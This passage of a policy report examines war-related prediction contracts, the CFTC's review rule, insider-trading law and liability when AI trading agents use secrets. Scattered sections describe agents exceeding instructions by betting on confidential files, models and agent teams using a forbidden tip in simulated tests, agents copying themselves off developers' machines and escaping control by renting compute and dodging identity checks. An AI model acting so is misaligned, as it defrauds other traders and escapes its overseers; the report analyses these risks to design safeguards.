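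Contracts on whether a leader will fall from power are harder to classify. "Maduro out by January 31", the source of nearly all of Van Dyke's alleged profit, would also have paid out if Maduro had resigned or died of natural causes. An exchange could argue that such a contract doesn't involve war, even if a military raid decides the outcome. The CFTC had a better answer to that argument under the 2011 wording, because a contract can "relate to" a war even if war isn't a condition for its payout.

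If a contract falls within the rule, the CFTC weighs several factors together. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) lists them as the contract's usefulness for hedging and price discovery, the reliability of its settlement, the risk of manipulation or market disruption, the possible misuse of confidential information, and the strain on the exchange's compliance systems. The agency expects the "overwhelming majority" of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war to fail this review.

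The CFTC has set a timetable for each review:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 days after listing | The CFTC must begin its review |
| Day 15 of the review | The exchange must have the CFTC's concerns in writing |
| Day 30 | The exchange may reply and offer changes or safeguards |
| Day 60 | The Director of Market Oversight may make a recommendation, if the General Counsel agrees |
| Day 70 | The exchange may respond to the recommendation |
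| Day 90 | The Commission may issue a final order |

The review can last longer only if the exchange asks for more time or agrees to it. If the Commission has issued no order by the end of the review, the contract may stay listed.

The CFTC's review timetable is too slow for the short-term contracts that suit insiders best. An exchange can itself certify that a new contract is lawful and open it for trading without waiting for approval. A final order could come as late as 100 days after listing. A contract on whether there will be an air strike this week would pay out before the CFTC had to send its concerns. The CFTC acknowledged in June that some contracts would trade before it could find them contrary to the public interest, and called this the "inevitable result" of how Congress wrote the law. It can ask an exchange to suspend trading during a review, but it found nothing in the statute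 that obliges the exchange to agree.

The gap may be narrower in practice. The deadlines are upper limits, so the CFTC could act sooner in an obvious case. Kalshi and its competitors also need the agency's goodwill for their sports business, which is worth far more to them than a few contracts on air strikes. One early order against a war contract would deter other exchanges from listing one, though a small new exchange looking for publicity would have less to lose by listing a war contract.

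Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, objected in September that the default treats the agency's failure to review a contract as approval, which could hamper a later commission that wanted to be stricter. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described the proposal more neutrally, saying that a review counts as concluded if the Commission issues no adverse order. Such a default matters most at an agency that is short of staff, and Shaw cites New York Times reporting that officials with industry connections have shrunk the CFTC's workforce.

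The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so no earlier than 2 February 2027. The 2011 regulation remains in force until then. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on that regulation as a flat ban on gaming contracts when it ruled for Nevada in a sports betting case. Kalshi's lawyer has already told the court that this reasoning no longer holds under the new rule, according to Sieroty (2026), *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*.

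### When trading on a secret is a crime

Commodity law has always allowed some traders to know more than others. A farmer may sell wheat futures because his own crop looks good, and a grain company may trade on its private knowledge of its orders. The CFTC's main anti-fraud provision, Rule 180.1, forbids anyone to deceive others "intentionally or recklessly" in connection with a swap, a futures contract or the sale of a commodity. Trading on a secret breaks the rule if the trader had a duty to keep it confidential or obtained it by fraud. An officer who bets on a planned raid has such a duty, but a stranger who overhears the officer in a bar may not.

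A second provision bars federal employees from trading for personal gain on non-public information from their jobs, or from passing it to someone else to trade on. It also covers people who steal such information from the government and use it. Lawyers call it the Eddie Murphy rule, after the actor's film *Trading Places*, in which two brokers try to get a secret crop report. The Van Dyke trial will test how well these laws work on an event market.

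Exchanges also police their own customers. One registered exchange closed two cases against members it accused of trading on non-public information, and the CFTC's enforcement division then issued an advisory on event markets in February 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

Much of this law depends on whether an event contract is a swap. The statutory definition includes a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The Ninth Circuit decided that Kalshi's sports contracts were wagers, not swaps, and sent the question of election contracts back to a lower court. War contracts fit the statutory definition better than sports contracts do, because a war can close shipping lanes and double the price of oil. If the courts decided that war contracts weren't swaps either, prosecutors could still charge wire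 fraud, which applies whatever the contract is called, but the CFTC would lose much of its authority over the trades.

Two bills in Congress would tighten the law. Representative Ritchie Torres introduced one in January 2026 that would bar federal officials and employees from trading contracts on government action if they have relevant inside information or could get it through their work. Including information they could get would make prosecution much easier, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove which briefing an official had read. The bill would not cover a friend who got the information from an official, so prosecutors would still need existing law for an arrangement like the one alleged in Israel.

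The Death Bets Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in March, would forbid registered exchanges from listing contracts on terrorism, assassination, war or a person's death. It would remove the CFTC's discretion over these contracts, so they could no longer trade for weeks before the agency decides. Both bills are still pending and will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027.

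### Exchanges outside American control

Neither the special rule nor the Death Bets Act would stop Polymarket's international platform from listing a war contract for a customer in Dubai. The CFTC's power over that platform comes from the 2022 settlement, which requires the company to keep Americans out. The agency and the Justice Department ended an earlier investigation of the company in July 2025, and the reported new inquiry also concerns American access. If the CFTC found violations, it could seek another fine and stricter controls on who can trade, but it could do little about foreigners using the platform to bet on wars.

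Individual traders are easier to prosecute. An American who places an illegal bet from the United States can be prosecuted there even if the exchange is abroad. Whether an officer in another country's army can be prosecuted depends on that country's law, and many countries wrote their betting laws with sports in mind.

Britain treats event contracts as bets, and an exchange needs a licence from the Gambling Commission to offer them there. Cheating at gambling is a crime that carries up to two years in prison, even if the cheat loses. In April 2025 the commission charged fifteen people, including a former Conservative member of parliament, over bets on the date of the 2024 general election. Betting on the date of a raid is closely similar, because in both cases a few people know the date before the public does. British prosecutors could use the cheating law without arguing over whether a bet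 is a swap.

France permits online betting on sport and horse racing but not on politics or war. After its gambling regulator began asking questions in November 2024, Polymarket stopped customers in France from placing trades. That did not protect the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport from tampering, because people can bet on Paris weather from anywhere. Singapore has blocked Polymarket's website and also punishes customers, who risk a fine of up to S$10,000 and six months in prison for betting with an unlicensed operator. Such measures probably deter casual gamblers much more than someone who expects to make $400,000 by trading on secret information.

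### Four answers to who is liable

In law, only people and organisations can be agents, so an AI agent does not qualify. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. A trade by someone's AI agent is therefore that person's trade. Most of the legal difficulty arises because information held by the AI agent does not automatically count as its owner's knowledge.

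Using an agent hardly changes the owner's liability if the owner ordered the trade. A staff officer who gives an agent the date of a raid and asks for the best contract knows the secret, breaks a duty and intends to profit. It is no defence that the program chose the contract and placed the order. The agent's logs may even help prosecutors, because they could contain the officer's exact instructions.

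The case is much harder when the owner did not know. If a defence contractor's finance agent finds a deployment schedule in the company's files and bets on it, nobody at the company meant to deceive anyone, so prosecutors would have to show recklessness. Courts have described this as a departure from ordinary care so extreme that it is hard to believe the person didn't realise what they were doing. A company's claim that it never imagined a program would do this is less plausible than it was a few years ago, because researchers have since published tests in which AI models traded on a forbidden tip. A company that gives an agent both secret files and a trading account, and tells it only to make money, has ignored a known risk. A hobbyist whose agent comes across a leaked document on the open web has a far better excuse.

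An owner who suspects where an agent's profits come from and stops reading its logs to avoid finding out could still be guilty, because American courts treat a person who deliberately avoids learning an obvious fact as if they knew it. That rule doesn't cover an owner who never thought to check.

It is also hard to say what the company knew. Its files contained the schedule and the bet came from its account, but no employee knew about both. Courts have sometimes added together what different employees knew, but they are reluctant to do so for crimes that require intent, because it is strange to punish a company for a guilty intent that none of its employees had.

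The law could make owners pay without proving what they knew. Suppose an agent wins $100,000 with a secret its owner never heard of, and investigators have a 25% chance of tracing the trade. If an owner who is caught only has to return the winnings, the expected cost is $25,000, and careless supervision still brings in $75,000 on average. To remove the gain, the authorities would have to take

$100,000 ÷ 0.25 = $400,000

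from each owner they catch. The Commodity Exchange Act allows roughly that much when somebody has broken it, since a court can order the return of the profit and add a penalty of three times the gain. But the owner in this example may not have broken it.

Brokers already work under a stricter standard. The CFTC requires the firms it registers to supervise their staff and their customers' accounts diligently, and it can punish poor supervision without showing that the firm wanted anyone to break the law. An ordinary customer who runs a trading agent has no such duty. Extending the duty to these customers would close much of the gap, but it would sometimes punish an owner who took sensible care. A milder version would make every owner return any profits the agent made by trading on a secret, and would penalize only owners who hadn't put reasonable controls on the agent.

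The developer of the model is a less likely defendant. Helping someone break commodity law is an offence only if the helper acted wilfully, and a company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of people seldom knows what one customer's agent is doing. Traders on the losing side would also struggle to sue the developer for negligence or a defective product, because American courts rarely let people recover purely financial losses in such suits. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for lost bets.

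There is still a good argument for holding developers responsible for part of the harm, because they can change how an agent behaves in thousands of accounts at once, while each owner can watch only their own. In the simulated insider-trading tests, general training in honesty made models less likely to use the tip. A developer that knows its model trades on stolen secrets and sells it for trading anyway would have trouble defending itself even under present law.

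If nobody controls the agent, there may be no one to prosecute or sue. Investigators could look for whoever released it. Someone who deliberately released an agent with a wallet and instructions to make money might well count as reckless, but an owner who lost control of it through a hack probably would not. If the agent copied itself out of a developer's computers, the developer might have been careless about security without committing fraud.

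American prosecutors regularly sue to confiscate digital currency without convicting its owner, but they usually have to show that it came from a crime. If a hacker stole the secret the agent traded on, the theft may be enough. If the agent found the secret itself and no person intended any wrongdoing, it is unclear who committed the crime.

Software without an owner has already caused trouble for American regulators. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes digital currency to hide where it came from. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction the service's unchangeable smart contracts, because nobody could own or control them and so they were not property. The money in an AI agent's wallet would still be property, but the program that controls it might have no owner.

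Rules based on knowledge and intent work well when one person learns the secret, decides to use it and collects the money. An AI agent can split those steps, so that an unwitting owner collects the money without having made the decision. If nobody is in charge of the agent, no person has made the decision or collected the money. Changing the standard of proof could help in cases against an owner, but not in cases where there is no defendant.

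### Should war contracts be legal at all?

Because misuse is hard to punish after the event, some people would rather ban war bets. The CFTC made much of the case for doing so in June, although it chose not to impose a flat ban. It argued that the people who know most about a coming attack are legally barred from trading on it, so the price is a poor guide to the real danger and could distract the authorities. It also said that anyone who learns of a plot should tell the police rather than bet on it. Its other concerns were price manipulation, leaked secrets, disputed outcomes and the risk that someone would commit violence to win a bet.

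The agency's concerns that war prices contain little information and that they leak secrets can both be true, at different times. On most nights the price reflects guesswork, but on the night of a raid it may reflect an insider's purchases. Such a price is of little use to the public but may still help an enemy.

IATP, a farm and trade policy institute, also argues that assassination contracts differ from wheat contracts. A wheat contract helps people manage the price of something they grow or buy, and its price rests on reliable data from actual wheat sales. Assassinations can affect the economy too, but no comparable data exist for them. In DeFi Rate's *CFTC's Prediction Markets Rule Draws Scrutiny Over Public Interest Gaps*, law professor Ilya Beylin calls the 2011 ban "wiser" than a review after listing, because exchanges knew not to list such contracts and nobody had to take them down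 once people had bet. Eight senators likewise asked the CFTC to keep contracts on war and terrorism off registered exchanges.

The trading firm Susquehanna and the Coalition for Prediction Markets, an industry group, opposed a blanket ban. Both have a financial interest, but their main legal point is fair. Congress told the CFTC to decide whether contracts are contrary to the public interest, and the 2011 regulation skipped that step. Supporters of war contracts can also point to practical uses. An airline could hedge against the closure of its routes, and an aid agency could use the odds to decide whether to move its staff. A registered exchange knows its customers' names, and the rule described in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) will require it to collect data on traders' identities.

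They also argue that Americans will bet on war anyway, and that it is better for them to do so where investigators can find them. Moving them to a supervised American exchange would also weaken the offshore market. If the exchange drew away half of the shares on offer at each price, an anonymous insider offshore could make only half as much.

But professional traders would undo some of that by dealing on both exchanges. Suppose an insider pushes "Yes" up to 30 cents offshore while the same contract still costs 10 cents on the supervised American exchange. A firm with access to both can sell at 30, buy at 10 and keep 20 cents a share whatever happens. Its sales give the insider more shares to buy offshore. The insider's winnings would then come partly from customers of the supervised exchange. That exchange's identity checks would reveal the firm's name but not the insider's. Legal war betting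 would probably also attract people who don't bet on war today, which would increase the money flowing to insiders this way.

The two sides' arguments apply to different contracts. An airline worried about its routes needs protection for a season, and an aid agency wants to know whether a ceasefire will hold until spring. Neither gets much from a contract on whether bombs will fall on Tuesday, which is the kind most exposed to insiders and outcome manipulation. Banning the narrowest contracts before they open would therefore do honest users very little harm. Supervision is easier to justify than a ban for a contract on whether a war will end this year, because few people can secretly know or decide the answer. The CFTC can make this distinction under the December rule, but on its own reading of the statute it can do so only after an exchange has submitted the contract, and by then people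 may already be trading it.

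## Where else could such trading be stopped?

An American ban on war contracts would leave offshore exchanges open, but others besides regulators could obstruct the trading. A bet on a leaked secret needs someone to leak it, a company to supply the AI model, an exchange to take the order, a source to settle the contract, and usually another business to convert the winnings into ordinary money. Each is a chokepoint, a step that the trade or its proceeds must pass through and that an identifiable body controls. Some chokepoints mainly hinder people who deliberately misuse an agent, while others work better on agents that exceed their instructions or have nobody in charge.

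### Keeping secrets away from trading accounts

An employer can limit what its agents see and what they trade, and it can avoid giving the same agent both confidential files and a trading account. The defence contractor's finance agent in the earlier example could bet on a deployment schedule only because it had both. The company would lose very little by separating them, since a finance team rarely needs to see deployment schedules. The separation must also cover messages between agents. In the simulated insider-trading tests, teams of agents used the forbidden tip about twice as often as single agents, partly because one member's job was to pass it on.

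People are harder to control. Van Dyke had signed promises to keep military secrets but allegedly used one to place a bet. Many banks go further and make staff report their personal trading accounts, and an army could ask the same of anyone who plans operations. Honest soldiers would lose some privacy, and the rule would miss a soldier who opened an account in secret or passed the information to a friend.

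A ministry could also look for leaks with a canary trap, an old method in which each copy of a plan carries a different false date. Contracts that name a single day suit this method, because a large bet on one of the false dates would point to the copy that leaked. It would work equally well if an AI agent had stolen the file. But officials who believed a false date could make mistakes, so a ministry could not do this often.

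### Caps and permissions for the agent

Whoever runs a trading agent can limit it directly. *Prediction Arena* kept each model's $10,000 in a separate account, with a 15% cap on any one market. The software also blocked borrowing, transfers to other accounts and any purchase the account could not cover. The models had no access to files or other programs, and people monitored the test.

These limits protect the operator's money better than they protect a secret. The cap allowed a stake of $1,500, which would buy about 20,000 shares at 7.4 cents each, the average price Van Dyke paid on his main contract. If the bet won, the profit would be nearly $19,000.

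A cap on the number of shares does more to reduce the motive for misuse. In the thin market described earlier, an agent with nobody in charge bought 10,000 shares, raised the event's chance from 10% to 60% for $20, and expected to make $1,880. If it could buy only 1,000 shares, it would pay 12.5 cents on average. With the same 10% risk of losing the payout, it would expect to make

1,000 × (0.60 − 0.125) − $20 − $60 = $395.

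Forging a report would still be profitable because it costs so little. But the cap would make the plan in the deep market unprofitable, because the person would face costs and risks of $51,000 to gain at most $500.

An exchange could set such a cap for every customer. The cap would annoy honest traders with large positions and leave fewer shares on offer for everyone else. It also fails if one trader can hold many accounts, so the exchange must know who its customers are.

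AI developers are less able to stop such trading. The large companies' usage policies forbid fraud, and a developer can close the account of a customer who breaks them. But an order to buy 5,000 "Yes" shares looks the same whether the buyer has read the news or a stolen file, so the developer can tell the difference only if the secret appears in the agent's instructions or documents. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Training models to be honest helps only partly, as the simulated insider-trading tests showed.

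Brokers that let customers connect agents are better placed to stop such trading. They know the customer, and they can tell that an order came through the agent's connection. A broker could ask the customer to approve any such order for a contract on war. Approval would take an honest customer a minute, and if the agent had exceeded its instructions, the customer could ask why it was trying to buy the shares. This would not stop a customer who had told the agent to place the bet.

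Technical limits can also fail, as they did before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Who is opening the account?

Kalshi requires customers to prove their identity, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2026 it began to score new markets by their risk of insider trading and manipulation, and to ask customers for employment details in the riskiest ones. Boston 25 News' *Kalshi to collect employment info from customers trading in some high-risk markets* reports that the company will bar anyone it presumes to be an insider from trading in the relevant market. The Miami Herald lists national security and geopolitical events, such as the war in Iran, among the subjects most likely to require these details.

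Kalshi has described the checks in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It says it can screen out insiders before they trade, but also that it will use the employment data only if it sees suspicious activity in the market. If the second statement is right, the data will mainly help investigators after the trades have been made.

Kalshi says its screening tools have stopped at least 100 potential insider trades. NPR's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races* reports more than 100 in the first quarter of 2026, before the employment checks began. If these are the same trades, they are evidence that Kalshi's older methods work, but not that the employment checks do.

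NPR reports that since May, Kalshi has compared its customers' names with the campaign staff listed in federal election records, and Kalshi says it has blocked dozens of them from betting on their own races. But one campaign worker listed in the records showed NPR proof of having managed to trade. Two former election commissioners said the records omit volunteers and many lawyers, pollsters and subcontractors. The records also don't list anyone's friends or relatives.

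Screening for military insiders would be harder still. There is no public list of the people planning a raid, and a government would be unwise to give one to a betting company. Screening by employer would flag a defence contractor's corporate account, which would help if an AI agent had exceeded its authority, but it would also flag many soldiers who know nothing about the operation. It could still miss an arrangement like the one alleged in Israel.

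Polymarket's international platform is in a much weaker position to stop such trading. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective said in August that the platform did not require customers to identify themselves. On 4 May 2026, Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into the suspected tampering with weather sensors. *Promotion of illegal gambling services*, a notice from the French gambling regulator ANJ about blocking the site, says the case showed that Polymarket had no system for identifying French and European users.

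Polymarket has since tightened its controls, at least for some customers. Biometric Update's *Polymarket’s VPN crackdown puts prediction market ID controls under scrutiny* reports wider identity checks and stricter action against people who hide their location. According to Gizmodo, the company now asks for identification from users who hold unusually large positions or move large sums quickly. Ordinary trading from a wallet remains open to anyone in a permitted region. Such checks might catch a trader with several hundred thousand shares, but probably not one who needs to win only $20,000.

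Even full identity checks don't keep out every dishonest customer. Polymarket's American exchange reportedly has them, but in February 2026 a payment processor was rejecting more than 80% of the company's US deposits as fraudulent. *WSJ: Polymarket Dropped a Laundering Control as Fraudsters Ran $10m Through It* (Tupikova, 2026) also reports that the head of compliance resigned after writing up the problem.

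Identity checks reduce honest customers' privacy, and some of them object. PYMNTS's *Polymarket Debuts New ID Verification Measures for Customers* quotes a user who asked whether the company was trying "to destroy everything". The complaint is reasonable from someone whose government punishes political betting. A platform that checks everybody may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Watching the trades

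Surveillance can catch people who pass the initial checks. Kalshi told Fortune that it reports all trades to the CFTC every day and has built monitoring systems like those used in the stock market. According to NPR, it opened more than 150 insider trading investigations in the first quarter of 2026 and referred at least 20 cases to the authorities. Some of those referrals may have come from older cases. Polymarket says it has made nearly 100 referrals, one of which led to an arrest.

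These counts show that the exchanges investigate suspicious-looking trades, but not how much they miss. They also suggest that most of these trades have an innocent explanation or leave too little evidence to act on. An exchange that froze every account it investigated would therefore punish many honest traders.

The CFTC approved a rule on 23 November 2026 that will give investigators more information about traders. According to *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026), registered exchanges will have to send the agency each trader's name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer every day, as well as the identity of anyone who guarantees the account or holds at least a 10% financial interest in it. Under the proposed version, exchanges would keep this information for at least five years after a contract ended, according to Seward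 & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*.

The new regime begins on 29 January 2027, as Tupikova reports, but exchanges have until about 30 November 2027, twelve months after the rule's official publication, to start sending the identity files. The January deadline, 60 days after publication, covers public trade data and reports on how contracts settled. Reports on large positions follow on 26 July 2027.

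The identity files should help most with people who spread their bets across several exchanges, because the CFTC could match the names. They should also make it easier to trace an overstepping agent to its owner. Gayed's list doesn't include whether a person or a program placed the orders, so the CFTC might not know that the trader was an AI agent. The larger gap is that the rule doesn't cover Polymarket's international platform.

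Reports on large positions could also miss profitable insider trades. The proposal set the threshold at 125,000 contracts. Van Dyke's main holding was more than three times that size, but a trader who buys at 35 cents or less needs at most about 82,000 shares to win $53,000, the average for the suspected military insiders.

Informants can give investigators information that isn't in trading data. The CFTC pays them a share of what it collects if the penalties come to more than $1 million. A September 2026 rule presumes a share of 30% for awards of up to $5 million, according to Newsroom America. If the agency took Van Dyke's alleged profit and a penalty of three times that amount, it would collect about $1.64 million, and an informant could receive about $490,000, more than he allegedly made. The same penalties for a $53,000 win would come to $212,000, which is below the threshold, so the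 informant would get nothing. If an AI agent traded with nobody in charge of it, there would also be no colleagues to report the trading.

These methods usually work after the trade. By then the price has moved, bots may have copied the bet, and an enemy may have seen it. An arrest can deter other insiders, but the raid is no longer secret.

An exchange can act faster by halting trading. Polymarket stopped all trading on its international platform on 29 October 2026 after a security incident at an outside supplier, as ABC News' *Polymarket paused international trading after security issue* (2026) reports. The company can therefore close its market even though trades settle on a blockchain. But halting a single contract on an air strike because a trader seemed to have inside knowledge would itself signal that a strike may be coming. Random halts, or a short pause after every large price jump,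 would reveal less, though they would sometimes leave honest traders unable to sell.

### Making a false record harder to cash

Safeguards at settlement hinder people and agents who tamper with the record, but they do little to stop insiders, because the raid an insider bets on really happens.

The simplest safeguard is to use more than one resolution source. No other weather station near Paris recorded the sudden heat at Charles de Gaulle airport, so a contract based on the middle reading of three stations would have ignored it. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of corrupting any one source. If a contract needs two of three sources to agree, and the three are independent, the chance of corrupting at least two is

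(3 × 0.1² × 0.9) + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

War reports are rarely that independent, since three newspapers may all rely on the same military spokesman. An AI agent could also approach all three sources with little more effort than approaching one. Honest traders would face more disputes, because good sources often disagree about a front line.

Delaying payouts also helps. A delay of a day or two would have defeated the false edit to the map of Myrnohrad. At 4% annual interest, a trader owed $1,000 loses about 11 cents for each day of waiting. But delay also gives bettors time to threaten people, as happened at Beit Shemesh. An exchange could reduce that danger by refusing new bets after the event's deadline, so that the stakes stop growing, although traders would then be unable to sell during a dispute.

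A delay could help against insiders by keeping their winnings on the platform for longer. If Polymarket had held large payouts to new accounts for a week, Van Dyke's alleged winnings would still have been there when outsiders noticed the odd trades. A blockchain platform would have to be designed so that its operator could hold winnings, and customers would have to trust the operator not to abuse that power. The operator would also need to delay withdrawals by anyone who sold their shares before settlement.

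The CFTC's November rule will require registered exchanges to report each contract's outcome, and the exact source that decided it, by noon on the next business day. The rule doesn't add a power to block an outcome, but investigators could use the reports to spot a source that keeps producing strange results. Gayed describes no requirement for exchanges to consult a second source.

### Following the money

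Winnings on Polymarket's international platform arrive as digital money, which most people eventually want to convert into ordinary currency. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that suspected insiders favoured well-known exchanges more than other longshot bettors did. This could help investigators, because large cryptocurrency exchanges generally check their customers' identities, so tracing winnings to one can lead to a name. The researchers could not identify the bettors, because some of the money passed through wallets that pool many users' funds, and outsiders cannot easily tell which customer's money came out. The businesses that run these wallets may have records, and the Collective urged the authorities to subpoena those records, though subpoenas work best on companies in cooperative countries.

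Gizmodo notes that Polymarket customers trade with USDC, a type of digital dollar called a stablecoin. Its issuer can also block a particular wallet from sending or receiving USDC, which freezes the money before it reaches an exchange.

Freezing funds has worked on a large scale after thefts. Basis Desk's *CFTC Mandates Event Contract Trader IDs as Market Recovers* (2026) cites the blockchain-analysis firm Elliptic, which found that about $2.85 billion stolen from the exchange Binance by North Korean hackers remained frozen in November. The hackers had moved $247 million through services that mix different people's bitcoin. Freezing would work less well against insider trading, because the victim of a theft of billions raises the alarm at once, while people who lose to an insider usually think they made a bad bet.

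Freezing wallets can hurt honest users too. An issuer may block the wrong wallet or obey a government that wants to silence a critic, and the owner may wait months for a decision. A suspected insider who has been identified and has a lawyer can treat this as an ordinary legal dispute, but an agent with nobody in charge would have no one to contest the freeze for it.

### What still holds when nobody is in charge

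The table gives a rough judgement of how much each chokepoint would hinder misuse, depending on who is behind the agent. It adds rented computing to the chokepoints, which matters mainly when no owner is paying for the agent.

| Chokepoint | Who controls it | A person orders the misuse | The agent oversteps | Nobody is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to secrets | Governments and employers | Weak, if the person already knows the secret | Strong, if the agent cannot both read files and trade | Depends on computer security |
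| Caps and permissions | Operators, brokers and AI developers | Weak, because the operator can remove its own limits | Strong | Weak, unless a company hosts the model |
| Account opening | Exchanges | Moderate on Kalshi, weak on Polymarket's international platform | Moderate, because it identifies the owner | Strong, but only where every customer must prove an identity |
| Surveillance | Exchanges and regulators | Moderate but slow | Moderate but slow | Weak, beyond closing the account |
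| Settlement | Exchanges and resolution sources | Moderate against false records | Moderate against false records | Moderate against false records |
| Cashing out | Cryptocurrency exchanges, banks and stablecoin issuers | Moderate | Moderate, once someone suspects the trade | Strong against digital dollars, weak against bitcoin |
| Computing | Cloud and AI companies | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

Employment checks and the threat of prison cannot stop an agent with nobody in charge, but identity checks might. The agent has no legal identity, so it cannot honestly pass a check that takes a person five minutes. It would have to pay or trick somebody into lending it their name, and that person might tell others, keep the money or ask questions. Models struggled with identity checks in the RepliBench tests, though newer ones may do better.

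The agent also needs computing for as long as it runs. An insider has to escape notice for a week or two, while the agent has to pay a supplier every month. If the supplier has a 10% chance of spotting and closing its account each month, the agent's chance of lasting a year is

0.9¹² ≈ 28%.

An agent running as several copies with different suppliers would last longer than a single copy, and a small model would need less rented hardware. Cloud companies also have little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would give them a reason, by requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule would not cover computers that the agent had hijacked, or the decentralised networks that Marino and Juels describe.

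Third, the agent needs a payment route. An agent that pays its suppliers in digital dollars never has to use a bank, so it may never face the check at cashing out. It still depends on the company that issues those dollars. The issuer could freeze a suspicious wallet until its owner provided identification. This would only delay an honest owner, but an agent with nobody in charge would lose everything in the wallet. Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this, but the agent would have to convert it to digital dollars to bet on an exchange that uses them.

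The most useful controls in this case therefore require a person at some point, whether to open the account, rent the computer or reclaim the money. Polymarket's international platform still doesn't require a person to open an account for small trades, so an agent that already had a wallet and a few thousand dollars could place a bet there without involving anyone.
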